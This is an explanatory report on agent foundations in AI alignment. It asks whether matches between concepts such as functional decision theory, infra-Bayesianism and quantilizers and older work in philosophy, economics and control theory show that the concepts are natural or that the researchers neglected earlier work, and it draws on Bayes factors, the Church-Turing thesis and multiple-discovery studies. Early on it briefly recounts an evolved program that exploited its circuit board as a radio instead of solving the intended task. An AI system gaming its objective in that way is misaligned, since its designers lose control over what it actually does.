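# When alignment theory matches older scholarship: independent confirmation or reinvention

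## The dispute and what a reader needs to follow it

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that seeks a mathematical account of idealized agents, which researchers hope will help make AI systems safe. An agent here is anything that forms some picture of its surroundings and acts to bring about certain outcomes, such as a person, a firm, a chess program, or a future machine more capable than any of them. Over roughly the last fifteen years, researchers in the field have proposed several concepts that closely resemble older ideas from philosophy, economics and control theory (the mathematics of steering a system over time). A match is a pair of concepts, one newer and one older, that are similar enough to compare formally.

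People disagree about what it means when alignment theory matches older scholarship. Some take the match as evidence for the later concept, since two groups seem to have reached the same idea independently. Others fault the researchers, who could have found the idea in the older literature. The disagreement matters more because agent foundations has few other ways to check its results.

### A field with few outside checks

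*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the research programme that gave the field its name. Soares and Fallenstein both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They argued that testing alone could not establish that a very capable machine was safe, because a powerful search process finds solutions its designers never considered. In one of their examples, two engineers set a program to evolve an oscillator, and the program instead turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers.

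Soares and Fallenstein wanted not only tests but also an exact statement of the problem that such a machine is supposed to solve. They used computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of possible moves. No machine could search the whole tree, but the description gave programmers the concepts they needed. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to do the same for intelligence in general. They named four topics: how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, how it should make decisions, how it should assign probabilities to logical facts it doesn't have time to work out, and how it can reason about agents smarter than itself.

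They also confined themselves to problems that few others were working on, and left out program verification because an active community already studied it. They kept decision theory, though philosophers and economists had worked on it for decades. Presumably Soares and Fallenstein thought that the existing answers did not suit their problem. Any match between their decision theory and the older work counts somewhat against that judgement.

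MIRI was the field's main institution for about ten years. Other contributors worked alone or in loose association with it. Vanessa Kosoy, whose work this report discusses below, was a MIRI research associate with more than 15 years of software engineering experience when Filan (2022) interviewed her for *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. In June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected this kind of work to yield significant results in the time they thought was left.

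Progress in agent foundations is hard to judge, and experiments play almost no part in the work. Altair writes in *My research agenda in agent foundations* that he could run some, but only to tick off a scientific virtue, since he does not believe they would advance his research. He looks for other sources of feedback, but a commenter on his post still worries about how anyone would know that they were making real progress. Dovetail, a research group in the field, acknowledges in *Our research agenda* that its problems lack well-defined criteria of success. Part of the task is to find definitions that other people will accept.

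Outside referees are scarce too. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) grouped papers and forum posts by textual similarity and found that theoretical work tends to appear on the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site, while applied work tends to appear as preprints. The largest of their five clusters, labelled "alignment foundations", holds 988 articles, and the five most prolific authors have 444 bylines between them. The count is a rough guide because it treats short posts and long papers alike and stops in 2022. Still, in a literature this concentrated, authors are largely one another's readers.

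Some alignment theory has appeared in academic venues. MIRI's researchers have published at workshops, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented functional decision theory, one of the field's main ideas, in the *Journal of Philosophy*. But *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, a forum post, notes that academic decision theorists had said little about the idea in public. Because the field has so few experiments and referees, a matching older result from outsiders can look like a valuable check.

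### Expected utility, belief and policy

The concepts in dispute are mostly changes to one calculation. Suppose a grower must decide whether to pick her grapes today or wait a week. If she picks today, the crop is worth 70. If she waits, it will be worth 100 if the week stays dry and 20 if it rains. These numbers are utilities, which measure how much she values each outcome. She gives a dry week a probability of 0.7. This is how confident she is, and a neighbour with different information could reasonably choose a different number. Her probabilities for all the possibilities must add up to 1. Together they form a probability distribution, which in this setting is her belief about the weather.

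The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For waiting, this comes to

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76,

which beats the 70 she gets by picking. So she waits. Had her probability of a dry week been below 0.625, she would have picked.

A policy is a rule that fixes in advance what an agent will do after each thing it might observe. Suppose the grower will hear a forecast tonight, and the forecaster is right four times in five whichever weather is on its way. Her best policy is to wait if she hears "dry" and to pick if she hears "rain". The chance that the forecaster announces a dry week and is right is 0.56; that he announces one and is wrong, 0.06; that he announces rain, 0.38. The policy is therefore worth

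0.56 × 100 + 0.06 × 20 + 0.38 × 70 = 83.8.

Waiting regardless is worth 76, picking regardless 70, and doing the opposite of what the forecast suggests 62.2.

She could also have skipped the planning and revised her belief once the forecast came. After "rain", her probability of a dry week drops to about 0.37 and waiting is worth about 49, so she picks, as the policy required. In ordinary problems, planning ahead and deciding on the spot lead to the same choice. This agreement depends on her being able to assign one probability to each event, and on nobody else responding to what she is disposed to do. Either way, her choice is only as good as the utilities she started with. Each of the three main pairs concerns what to do when one of these conditions fails.

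### The three main pairs

Suppose a merchant will pay a grape grower an advance only if he predicts that she will deliver the grapes later, when she could sell them elsewhere for more. He is a good judge of character, and the two will never deal again. The grower therefore wants to be someone who will deliver, even though she would make more on the day by selling elsewhere. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier defended constrained maximization, the view that a rational person will be disposed to cooperate with those she expects to cooperate, even where defecting would pay more. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed that an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision function wherever anyone computes or predicts that function. A grower who followed either proposal would deliver. Causal decision theory (CDT)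 is the rule of choosing the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. A grower who followed it would take the advance, if she could get it, and sell elsewhere.

In the second pair, the problem is the probabilities. The grower may be unable to settle on 0.7 and find anything from 0.5 to 0.8 defensible. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a foundation for maxmin expected utility, a rule that finds each act's lowest expected utility over such a set of distributions and chooses the act for which it is highest. Under this rule, waiting counts as only 60, its value at a probability of 0.5, so she picks today. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, writing as Vanessa and Diffractor, built a theory of learning and decision on a generalized version of these sets, for agents whose world is too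 complex for them to model.

The utilities may be wrong as well. If the figure of 100 leaves out some harm that late picking does to the vines, a machine that maximizes the figure will do the harm. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed an alternative to maximizing, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer draws at random from the best few per cent of a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a human would be likely to take. A decade earlier Kappen, in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, and then Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, had studied the control problems from which KL control grew. Todorov penalized the controller for moving the system away from its uncontrolled behaviour, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Both approaches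 pursue a goal while staying near a starting distribution, but Kappen and Todorov wanted control problems they could solve efficiently, whereas Taylor wanted a machine that would not carry a faulty goal to extremes.

### Two readings, and why they are not rivals

A natural concept is one that the problem itself leads to, so people who start from different places tend to arrive at it. Researchers in agent foundations describe their mathematics in similar terms. One of the developers of infra-Bayesianism, looking back on the theory, said that a device that had first seemed like a hack now "pops straight out when you make all the math as elegant as possible". A match with an earlier author would be better evidence that a concept is natural than elegance within one theory, because it does not depend on the taste of the people who built the theory.

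Schwarz, a decision theorist, made a specific complaint of neglect in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he published the referee report he had written for a philosophy journal on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He observed that their theory closely resembles Gauthier's proposal and another by Justin Fisher, and added, "Neither is mentioned." The version that Yudkowsky and Soares put online names Gauthier once, in a list of people who had explored similar ideas. It is unclear which draft Schwarz read, but listing Gauthier's name does not provide the comparison he was asking for.

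Both readings can be true of the same case, because naturalness is a property of the concept and neglect is something researchers do. The two tend to occur together, since a match supports naturalness only if the later authors reached the concept without drawing on the earlier work, and the most common way to do that is not to have read it. If Yudkowsky and Soares had worked from *Morals by Agreement*, the resemblance would be evidence only about their sources. A defender of the field therefore cannot answer the charge of neglect by pointing to independence. That more or less concedes the charge, and she would have to argue instead that the neglect did little harm.

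People in this dispute use "reinvention" to mean at least four things. One is independent rediscovery, the case just described, which also happens in well-established fields. *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2010) credits several groups with independently finding the class of control problems that includes KL control. Another is renaming, which gives a known idea a new label and adds nothing. Readers can't always tell renaming from rediscovery by the equations alone. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009) uses the label "KL control problems", and Todorov's differently named formulation is equivalent, according to *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*. To find out whether anyone merely relabelled someone else's idea, one needs dates, citations and people's own accounts.

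Application uses a known idea on a new problem. MIRI presented the quantilizer partly in this way, as a formal version of "satisficing", the old idea of settling for an option that is good enough. It therefore credited an earlier idea from the start, though not KL control. Extension keeps the earlier idea as a special case and covers more. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, an entry in an online mathematics reference, describes the theory's basic objects as generalizing credal sets (sets of distributions like the grower's range from 0.5 to 0.8), which in turn generalize single distributions. Kosoy and Appel may or may not have read the related work in economics, but they said in their opening summary that they were building on "imprecise probability", the research area to which credal sets belong.

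### Natural, correct, useful

A concept that many people reach independently can still be wrong. People who watched the sky in many places wrongly concluded that the sun moves around a motionless earth. Their conclusion was natural in the sense used here, because what they saw led directly to it.

Something similar could hold in decision theory. Schwarz grants that refusing blackmail, or cooperating with one's twin in a prisoner's dilemma, has an apparent advantage, and that situations like these have come up often in human evolution. He therefore understands why people are drawn to a theory that endorses these choices, but he still calls its recommendations "insane". He thinks the way to get well-behaved agents is to make them care about others, or give them some pride, while they still reason as causal decision theory requires. Finding another author who reached Gauthier's conclusion would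 not refute Schwarz, because he disputes the conclusion itself.

A definition can be natural and correct without being useful to anyone who has to build a safe machine, perhaps because no real system resembles the idealized agent or because the work will take too long. When Soares and Yudkowsky lost faith in their own team's programme, they said the reason was time, not that the concepts were wrong.

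### Four questions for each case

The same questions apply to every pair in the following sections. The first is whether the two ideas are the same. Two rules that agree on one famous puzzle may disagree on the next, so the test is to write both down exactly and find where their recommendations differ. If the resemblance disappears, it is not evidence that the idea is a natural one, nor does it justify a complaint that alignment researchers neglected older work.

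Dates cannot establish whether alignment researchers reached an idea independently of older scholarship. Researchers who never read a book may have learned its argument from someone who did, from a seminar, or from a third text that both sides used.

A reader then has to ask whether the later work added a theorem, a wider range of problems, a method that can be run on a computer, or only new vocabulary. Dovetail lists existing results from other fields that might be reinterpreted as results about agents, and describes most of the list as work still to be done. If reinterpreting a result takes substantial effort, the later work may add a good deal even where the core idea is old.

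The remaining question is how much researchers lost by not knowing the earlier work. They may have spent years proving what was already in print, or missed objections that the earlier author had answered. They may also have lost very little. Schwarz's report shows how hard this is to measure. The missing comparison with Gauthier and Fisher was one of his many complaints, and he attributes the journal's rejection of the paper mainly to a presentation that was "not nearly as clear and accurate as it could be".

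## How much support a match gives to a concept

A match is evidence that a concept is natural only to the extent that the match would be less likely if the concept were not natural. Statisticians measure this with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Nobody has measured these probabilities for the matches in alignment theory, so the numbers that follow are invented, but they are still useful for finding out which assumptions affect the Bayes factor most.

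Suppose that a natural concept has a probability of 0.5 of matching something in the older literature, and that any other concept has a probability of 0.05 of doing so by luck. The Bayes factor of a match is then

0.5 / 0.05 = 10.

A reader applies the factor by multiplying her earlier odds by it. If she gave the concept a 20% chance of being natural, her odds were 1 to 4. After the match, they are 10 to 4, or a probability of about 71%.

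But this calculation takes it for granted that the later authors worked independently. Suppose that before looking for a match the reader gives a 30% chance to transmission, meaning that the idea reached the later authors through a book, a teacher or a conversation. In that case the match appears whether or not the concept is natural. The factor becomes

(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.65 / 0.335 ≈ 1.9,

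and her 20% rises only to about 33%. The same sum for other chances of transmission gives the following.

| Chance of transmission | Bayes factor of a match | Probability that the concept is natural, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 71% |
| 5% | 5.4 | 57% |
| 10% | 3.8 | 49% |
| 30% | 1.9 | 33% |
| 60% | 1.3 | 24% |

A 5% chance of transmission cuts the factor by almost half, because it roughly doubles the share of unnatural concepts that produce a match, which was one in twenty from luck alone. A 30% chance of transmission caps the factor at 1/0.3, or about 3.3, even if natural concepts always recur and lucky matches never happen.

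The match should also make the reader more inclined to suspect transmission. On these figures, her estimate of the probability of transmission rises from 30% to about 75%, because transmission explains the match so well. Only evidence about what the authors had read can lower it again.

The formula gives no weight to a transmitted idea. But people choose which ideas to pass on, and an idea that survives a move into a new field may have some merit. Accounting for this would raise the numbers only a little, since people also pass on ideas because they are easy to teach or because a famous person held them.

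### Looking for a match after the fact

So far the reader has had one chance of a match. In practice, someone develops a concept first, and then she or one of her readers goes through what they know of economics, philosophy and control theory in search of something similar. Suppose there are 50 older theories to compare, and each has a 2% chance of resembling the new concept by luck. The chance that at least one of them does is

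1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If a reader compares a concept with 50 older theories, and a concept with nothing special about it has a 2% chance of matching each one, such a concept will match at least one theory about 64% of the time. Even if every natural concept also had a match, finding one would give a Bayes factor of only 1/0.64, or about 1.6, in favor of the concept being natural. If the reader had instead named a single theory in advance, and a natural concept had an even chance of matching it, the factor would be 0.5/0.02, or 25. The 64% figure assumes that the 50 chances are independent. Older theories tend to resemble one another, so the true figure would be somewhat lower. Hardly anyone records how many theories they considered before finding a match, and nobody publishes a list of the theories that did not fit.

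A formal equivalence is much less likely to arise this way. Two ideas can resemble each other just because one describes them loosely, as when constrained maximization is likened to keeping one's promises, or a quantilizer to any advice to do things in moderation. An equivalence, by contrast, is a theorem that two definitions pick out exactly the same things. If each of the 50 older theories had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being provably equivalent to the new one by luck, the search would turn up an equivalence only about 5% of the time.

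Natural concepts won't often produce exact equivalences either, since authors with different purposes set up their problems differently. But if one natural concept in four did, the factor would be about 5, well above the 1.6 that a resemblance could reach in the same search. A sceptic can also check the proof of an equivalence, whereas she may not share someone else's sense that two ideas are alike.

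Some equivalences are unsurprising, because when two definitions share the same ingredients, proving them equivalent may amount to relabelling. Mathematicians seem more impressed when the definitions have little in common. *Varieties of confluence arguments, part 1* (Chen 2026) collects cases in which mathematicians treat a cluster of equivalent definitions as evidence. For example, the set theorists Kanamori and Magidor took the many equivalent definitions of weakly compact cardinals, a kind of very large infinite number, as "good evidence for the naturalness and efficacy of the concept". They thought a different list of equivalences went "much deeper".

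Chen grants that such remarks carry some weight as evidence, but finds it less and less clear what they are evidence of. He therefore separates three claims that an equivalence might support: that a formal concept is correct, that it is fruitful for further mathematics, and that its definition is robust. He thinks the philosophical role of the equivalences is relatively straightforward in only one famous case.

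### Computability in 1936

That case is the definition of computation. In the early 1930s logicians had an informal notion of an effective method, meaning a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity, and that would produce the answer in a finite number of steps. Long multiplication is an example. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had written that the main problem of mathematical logic was to find an effective method for deciding whether any given formula of a basic logical system was provable, and they expected that someone would find it. Proving that no such method exists first requires an exact definition of a method.

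By 1936 there were three definitions of a computable function, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997). Alonzo Church and his student Stephen Kleene had developed lambda-definability, which computes a function's values by repeatedly substituting expressions into one another. In it, the number *n* is an instruction to apply some operation *n* times, so doubling *n* means applying the operation *n* times and then *n* times again. Kurt Gödel had presented the general recursive functions, defined by equations from which each value follows. For doubling, the equations are d(0) = 0 and d(*n* + 1) = d(*n*) + 2. Alan Turing imagined a machine with a finite number of internal states that moves along a paper tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. It could double a row of strokes by crossing off each stroke and writing two new ones further along.

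Surprisingly, the three definitions agree about every function of the positive integers, not just simple ones such as doubling. Church and Kleene proved that the lambda-definable functions and the general recursive functions are the same. Turing learned of Church's proposal while preparing his own paper for publication, and quickly proved that his machines were equivalent to lambda-definability. Such a proof shows that each system can imitate the other. A machine can carry out the substitutions one at a time, and a lambda expression can encode a machine's state and tape so that substitution produces the next state and tape. Later definitions by Emil Post, Andrey Markov and others picked out the same functions.

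This precedent holds up well under the calculation above. Church and Turing worked independently. Church, Kleene and Gödel did not work in isolation from one another, which makes the first equivalence weaker evidence, but it was not found by searching for matches afterwards. Gödel had thought Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". As Chen tells it, Church answered that if Gödel would offer any definition that seemed even partly satisfactory, he would undertake to prove that lambda-definability included it. Gödel offered one, and Church and Kleene proved the two equivalent. In 1936 Post also published a definition and predicted that it would prove equivalent to the others. Because he made the prediction in advance, the 64% problem does not apply to it.

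Not all attempts to define computation agreed. The primitive recursive functions, which Thoralf Skolem introduced in 1923, were an earlier candidate, but they failed in 1928 when Ackermann described a function that is not primitive recursive even though a person can calculate it by rote.

Church argued in 1936 that the equivalence of two very different definitions of effective calculability strengthened the case for both. By 1952, Kleene could cite more definitions that picked out the same class of functions, and in his textbook he called their agreement "a strong indication that this class is fundamental". Robin Gandy, Turing's student, later named this the argument by confluence. Its conclusion is the Church-Turing thesis, which states that a Turing machine can compute any function that can be calculated by an effective method.

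In 1965 the logician Georg Kreisel objected that the equivalences do not support the thesis at all, because they show only that the definitions are either all right or all wrong. "What excludes the case of a systematic error?" he asked. Elliott Mendelson made the point more gently, suggesting that the definitions might all capture a concept close to effective computability but not the same as it.

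Kreisel is right about the logic, but his objection affects correctness and naturalness differently. If calculation leads anyone who thinks hard about it into the same mistake, the resulting concept is wrong but natural, like the belief that the sun circles the earth. But if everyone made the mistake because Hilbert's influence had taught a generation of logicians to think of calculation as shuffling symbols, the concept is neither correct nor natural. The equivalences would look the same in both cases.

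The best reply to Kreisel is to concede his point and rest the thesis on Turing's analysis of what a human clerk does when she computes. She writes symbols on paper, which we can imagine as ruled into squares. She can tell only finitely many symbols apart, see only so many squares at once and shift her gaze only so far at a time. What she does next depends on the symbols in front of her and her state of mind, and only finitely many states of mind matter. Turing then described a machine that works under the same limits, viewing several squares at once and jumping several squares at a time. An ordinary Turing machine can do whatever this machine does by taking more and smaller steps. So if the description of the clerk is accurate, the thesis follows.

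Shagrir reports in *Effective Computation by Humans and Machines* that this has become the dominant account of what Turing achieved. Gödel seems to have reacted similarly at the time. According to Kleene, Gödel accepted the thesis only after seeing Turing's formulation. The proof that his own definition was equivalent to Church's had apparently not convinced him.

Turing's analysis is also open to doubt. Gandy thought it passed much too briefly from two-dimensional paper to a one-dimensional tape. Gödel later questioned whether the number of states of mind has to be finite. Turing himself admitted that every argument for the thesis ultimately appeals to intuition. Still, these doubts concern particular premises, which a reader can judge one at a time. In the three main pairs, the nearest equivalent to Turing's clerk is probably Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for maxmin expected utility, because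 a reader can also judge those assumptions directly, without relying on who else reached the same rule.

People can also easily read too much into a convergence. Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, cited the agreement between the definitions as showing that they all describe the most general kind of machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this is a fallacy, since Turing and the others were analysing what a person can calculate by rote. A machine that performed each step in half the time of the step before would complete infinitely many steps in a finite time, and could compute functions that no Turing machine can. Such a machine may be impossible to build, but the convergence of 1936 does not rule it out.

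The same caution applies to any match between authors who asked different questions, as Todorov and Taylor did. Similarities in their mathematics would not by themselves be a reason to think Todorov's method is safe.

### Agreement between methods that share assumptions

Philosophers of science use the term "robustness analysis" for trusting a result because different methods agree on it. The standard statement is Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). In a simple case, a person who can both see and feel the edge of a table has good reason to think it is there, because sight and touch tend to go wrong in different ways. Wimsatt thought that scientists do the same with instruments, experiments and mathematical derivations. They look for what stays the same across several methods, and they try to find where the agreement stops and explain why.

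Wimsatt also warned that the methods must be at least partly independent, and that people tend to assume this independence on rather thin evidence. He called the result illusory robustness. If two thermometers were calibrated against the same faulty instrument, their agreement does little to show that either is accurate.

Wimsatt had taken the term "robust" from the biologist Richard Levins, who faced a harder problem because every one of his mathematical models of populations contained assumptions he knew to be false. In 1966 Levins proposed that a result could be trustworthy if several models with different false assumptions all implied it. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993. They argued that if we know one of the models is true, then whatever all the models imply is true, but we seldom know that. If we know that all of them are false, it is hard to see why their agreement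 should count as evidence, since it might reflect only something the models have in common and not anything about actual populations.

This objection fits agent foundations rather well. Theories of idealized agents make assumptions that are false of any real agent, and most of the theories in the three main pairs share many of them. Nearly all start with numerical utilities, and nearly all average over probabilities at some point. Two such theories could agree because of shared assumptions that come from expected utility theory.

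Defenders of robustness have tried to answer the objection by specifying more exactly what independence requires. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argued that one leading defence, by Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, relied on a kind of probabilistic independence that models cannot have. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* concedes much of this but argues that agreement between models can raise our confidence in a result a little without full independence. To become highly confident, we would have to show that every false assumption is independent of the others. The table above shows the same pattern for matches. With a 30% chance of transmission, the factor is 1.9, so the match still gives some support, but the reader can reach 71% only if she can rule transmission out.

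Stegenga and Menon point out in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that different materials and assumptions do not guarantee the relevant kind of independence. Two lines of evidence can differ in every visible way and still go wrong together, in which case they may support a hypothesis less in combination than either does alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of two results has a probability of 0.6 if a hypothesis is true and 0.4 if it is false. Each result alone has a Bayes factor of 1.5. But if a hidden flaw, present only when the hypothesis is false, tends to produce both results at once, the pair might have a probability of 0.3 if the hypothesis is true and 0.35 if it is false. The Bayes factor for the pair is then about 0.86, so seeing both results should make us slightly less confident in the hypothesis than we were at the start.

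A match can be too close to give a concept much support. If a later paper shares its central idea with an earlier one, that may count in favour of the idea. If it also shares an odd example and an arbitrary choice of convention, the obvious explanation is that someone read the earlier paper. When a concept is natural, independent researchers should agree on the features that the problem forces on them, but agreement on features they could have chosen differently points to copying.

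Jonah Schupbach proposes that a new method adds support when it can rule out some rival explanation of the results so far. This is a more practical test than asking whether two methods are independent. When the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen grains jiggling in water, one possible explanation was that the particles were alive. He ruled this out when he saw particles of powdered minerals do the same. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) examines the limits of this account when the methods are models, which are much harder to vary cleanly than a sample under a microscope.

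The test still gives some guidance on matches. The rival explanations of a match are that the idea passed from the older work to the newer one, that someone searched long enough to find a resemblance, and that the authors had a similar education. Finding a second resemblance in the same economics literature rules out none of these. A match between authors with very different educations would at least make the third explanation less likely.

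### Whether a multiple shows that a discovery was inevitable

Science in general also raises the question of how far a common education can explain agreement. The sociologist Robert Merton called a discovery a "multiple" if people made it more than once while working independently. Multiples are common, but *Multiple discoveries, inevitability, and scientific realism* (2021) argues that their abundance does not show that science had to turn out roughly as it did. It also argues that, because researchers rely so heavily on background knowledge, it is difficult to infer from a multiple that the result is true.

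The first of these conclusions is aimed at one side of an older debate. Ian Hacking defined contingentism as the view that a field of science could have developed differently and been just as successful, yet be incompatible with our actual science in some important way. *Scientific realism and the contingency of the history of science* defines inevitabilism as the denial of this view. One might expect multiples to support inevitabilism.

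A blog post, Measure for Measure's *Multiple discoveries and the nature of scientific knowledge* (2024), gives a clear version of the argument that multiple discoveries do not favor inevitabilism. Researchers in one field have learned the same theories and techniques, so they explore the same branch of a much larger tree of possible theories and, unsurprisingly, find the same things. There might still be unexplored branches, perhaps with a physics that has no quarks, that would have been just as successful. A contingentist should therefore expect about as many multiple discoveries as an inevitabilist does, so the Bayes factor between the two views is close to 1.

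The argument does real damage to the first calculation. The figure of 0.05 assumed that only luck could produce a match for a concept that was not natural. Suppose we now think it just as likely that a common education leads people to such a concept, and that when it does, the probability of a match is 0.5, as it is for a natural concept. The probability of a match for a concept that is not natural becomes

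0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.275,

and the factor falls from 10 to about 1.8, before anyone has considered transmission or searching.

But researchers share more background in some cases than in others. In the early eighteenth century, posthumous books by Seki Takakazu in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland both contained the numbers now called Bernoulli numbers, which each man had found while working out formulas for sums of powers. The two had learned mathematics in traditions with very little contact, so a common education explains much less here than it would for two postdocs down the corridor from each other. Judging a case like this one requires knowing how much the two parties had in common, not just that multiple discoveries are common in general.

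The claim that a concept is natural is also weaker than the claim that it was inevitable. *Narratives of contingency as historical evidence for philosophical arguments of contingency* reports that philosophers now widely treat claims of both inevitability and contingency as conditional. Claims of naturalness are inherently conditional, since they concern only people who take up a certain problem. A contingentist can accept such a claim and add that nobody had to take up the problem. Another civilization might have a successful science of behaviour that never describes anyone as maximizing a utility, so its scholars would have no use for a quantilizer.

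The same distinction applies to a study that seems to point the other way. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched over 40 million journal articles for papers that independently displaced the same earlier reference in later citations, and counted these as multiple discoveries. They conclude that breakthroughs tend to be multiple, and that Merton was right to credit historical context over individual genius. A contingentist can accept this and still hold that a different context might have produced a different discovery. The measure is also a rough guide to whether two discoveries are the same, because two papers can displace the same reference while proposing quite different things.

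The second conclusion of *Multiple discoveries, inevitability, and scientific realism* is that researchers' agreement on a new result may show only that it fits what they already accept, not that it is true, because they interpret the result in light of those existing views. This leaves the claim that a concept is natural largely unaffected, but it blocks the inference that a natural concept is correct, much as Kreisel's objection did.

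The argument from shared background also applies to Church and Turing in 1936. Both were working on Hilbert's problem and knew the tradition it came from, which explains why each wanted a definition of an effective method, and perhaps why each was satisfied with the one he found. It does much less to explain why Church's definition, based on substitution, and Turing's, based on a paper tape, cover exactly the same functions. For shared background to explain that too, their education would have to have led both men to equivalent definitions before either could have known they were equivalent. When two concepts only resemble each other, there is no proven equivalence to explain, and a common education may account for the whole match.

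## How often discoveries are made more than once

A match between two concepts is more surprising if discoveries are rarely made more than once. Sociologists have tried for about a century to find out how often this happens. Their answers range from a small fraction of one per cent of discoveries to nearly all of them, depending mostly on which discoveries they counted.

### The lists and Merton's claim

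In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", which listed 148 discoveries and inventions that several people had made independently. Well-known cases of this kind are the calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for patents almost simultaneously. In most of the 148 cases, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*, the people involved made their discovery within the same decade.

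Merton later assembled 264 cases and went further, proposing in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961) that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts, for example, that many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death and that other people made them again. Merton also noted that scientists worry a great deal about priority, which makes sense if they expect a rival to make the same discovery soon. The historian Brooke explains that, on this view, a discovery with one discoverer is a multiple that somebody forestalled by publishing first.

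A claim like this is hard to disprove, because any apparent exception can be attributed to forestalling. Scientists' worries show only what they believe about their rivals. Two years later, Merton was more careful, writing in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that were "still poorly identified". Historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many others worked on it and failed.

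### How chance produces multiples

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton asked whether multiples needed a special explanation. He noticed that lists of them contain many doublets (discoveries with two discoverers), fewer triplets and very few with more than three discoverers. In 1978 he argued that these frequencies fit a Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when there are many opportunities, each with a small chance of success.

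Suppose a hundred researchers work separately on a problem, and each has a one in a hundred chance of solving it. The expected number of solvers, written μ, is 1. The probability that exactly *k* of them succeed is approximately

P(*k*) = e^(−μ) μ^*k* / *k*!

With μ = 1, this gives the following.

| Number of discoverers | Share of possible discoveries |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 18% |
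| 3 | 6% |
| 4 or more | 2% |

In the calculation, about 26% of possible discoveries have at least two discoverers. Among the discoveries that anyone makes, the share is 42%. All the discoveries are equally ripe and equally difficult, so the multiples come from luck alone. The same luck leaves 37% of possible discoveries unmade, so science can make many discoveries more than once and still miss many others.

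Nobody can observe those missed discoveries, and the lists also leave out singletons, so μ has to be estimated from the multiples. In a Poisson distribution the ratio of triplets to doublets is μ/3, so a list with three times as many doublets as triplets suggests that μ is about 1. Simonton later simulated several versions of the process, in some of which researchers told one another about their successes or failures. The versions produced similar distributions of doublets and triplets but different numbers of missed discoveries.

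A match can support a concept's naturalness only if some concepts have a higher μ than others. If μ were the same for every concept, chance alone would determine which ones were discovered twice.

### Whether the discoveries are the same

All these counts depend on which discoveries the person counting treats as the same. Histories name Thomas Edison, Joseph Swan and Alexander Lodygin as inventors of the light bulb, though their lamps differed. The invention counts as a triplet if it is described as "an electric lamp with a glowing filament", but it may have only one inventor if it is described as a particular lamp that a household could use. Critics of the lists therefore object that they group different discoveries under a broad name.

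A loose rule for what counts as the same discovery makes repeated discoveries look more common. It also makes each one weaker evidence, since two people can easily arrive at the same broad description while disagreeing about all the details. *Re-inventing Willis*, a study of rediscovered mathematical models, uses a stricter rule and counts a rediscovery only when the later author reached the same result by the same mathematical approach. Michaël Bikard, who studies pairs of papers that report one discovery, says in INSEAD Knowledge that some pairs are more alike than others.

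Li and colleagues tried to take this decision out of the historian's hands by using citations. For any paper they count the later papers that cite it but none of its references (N₁), those that cite both it and its references (N₂), and those that cite only its references (N₃). They then calculate

D = (N₁ − N₂) / (N₁ + N₂ + N₃).

A high D means later researchers cite the new paper instead of the work it built on. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA has a D of 0.88. Its most cited reference is a paper by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey that wrongly proposed a triple helix.

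Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2 from their 40 million articles, and grouped those that shared a most cited reference. As a check, they compared the subject labels of high-D papers with those of the papers' most cited references. A paper and its most cited reference shared a label 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% for papers paired at random.

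A few references had far more successors than expected under a Poisson distribution, which gave the results a long tail. Li and colleagues found the same shape in Merton's 264 cases, Simonton's 1,434, and 880 from a database of protein structures.

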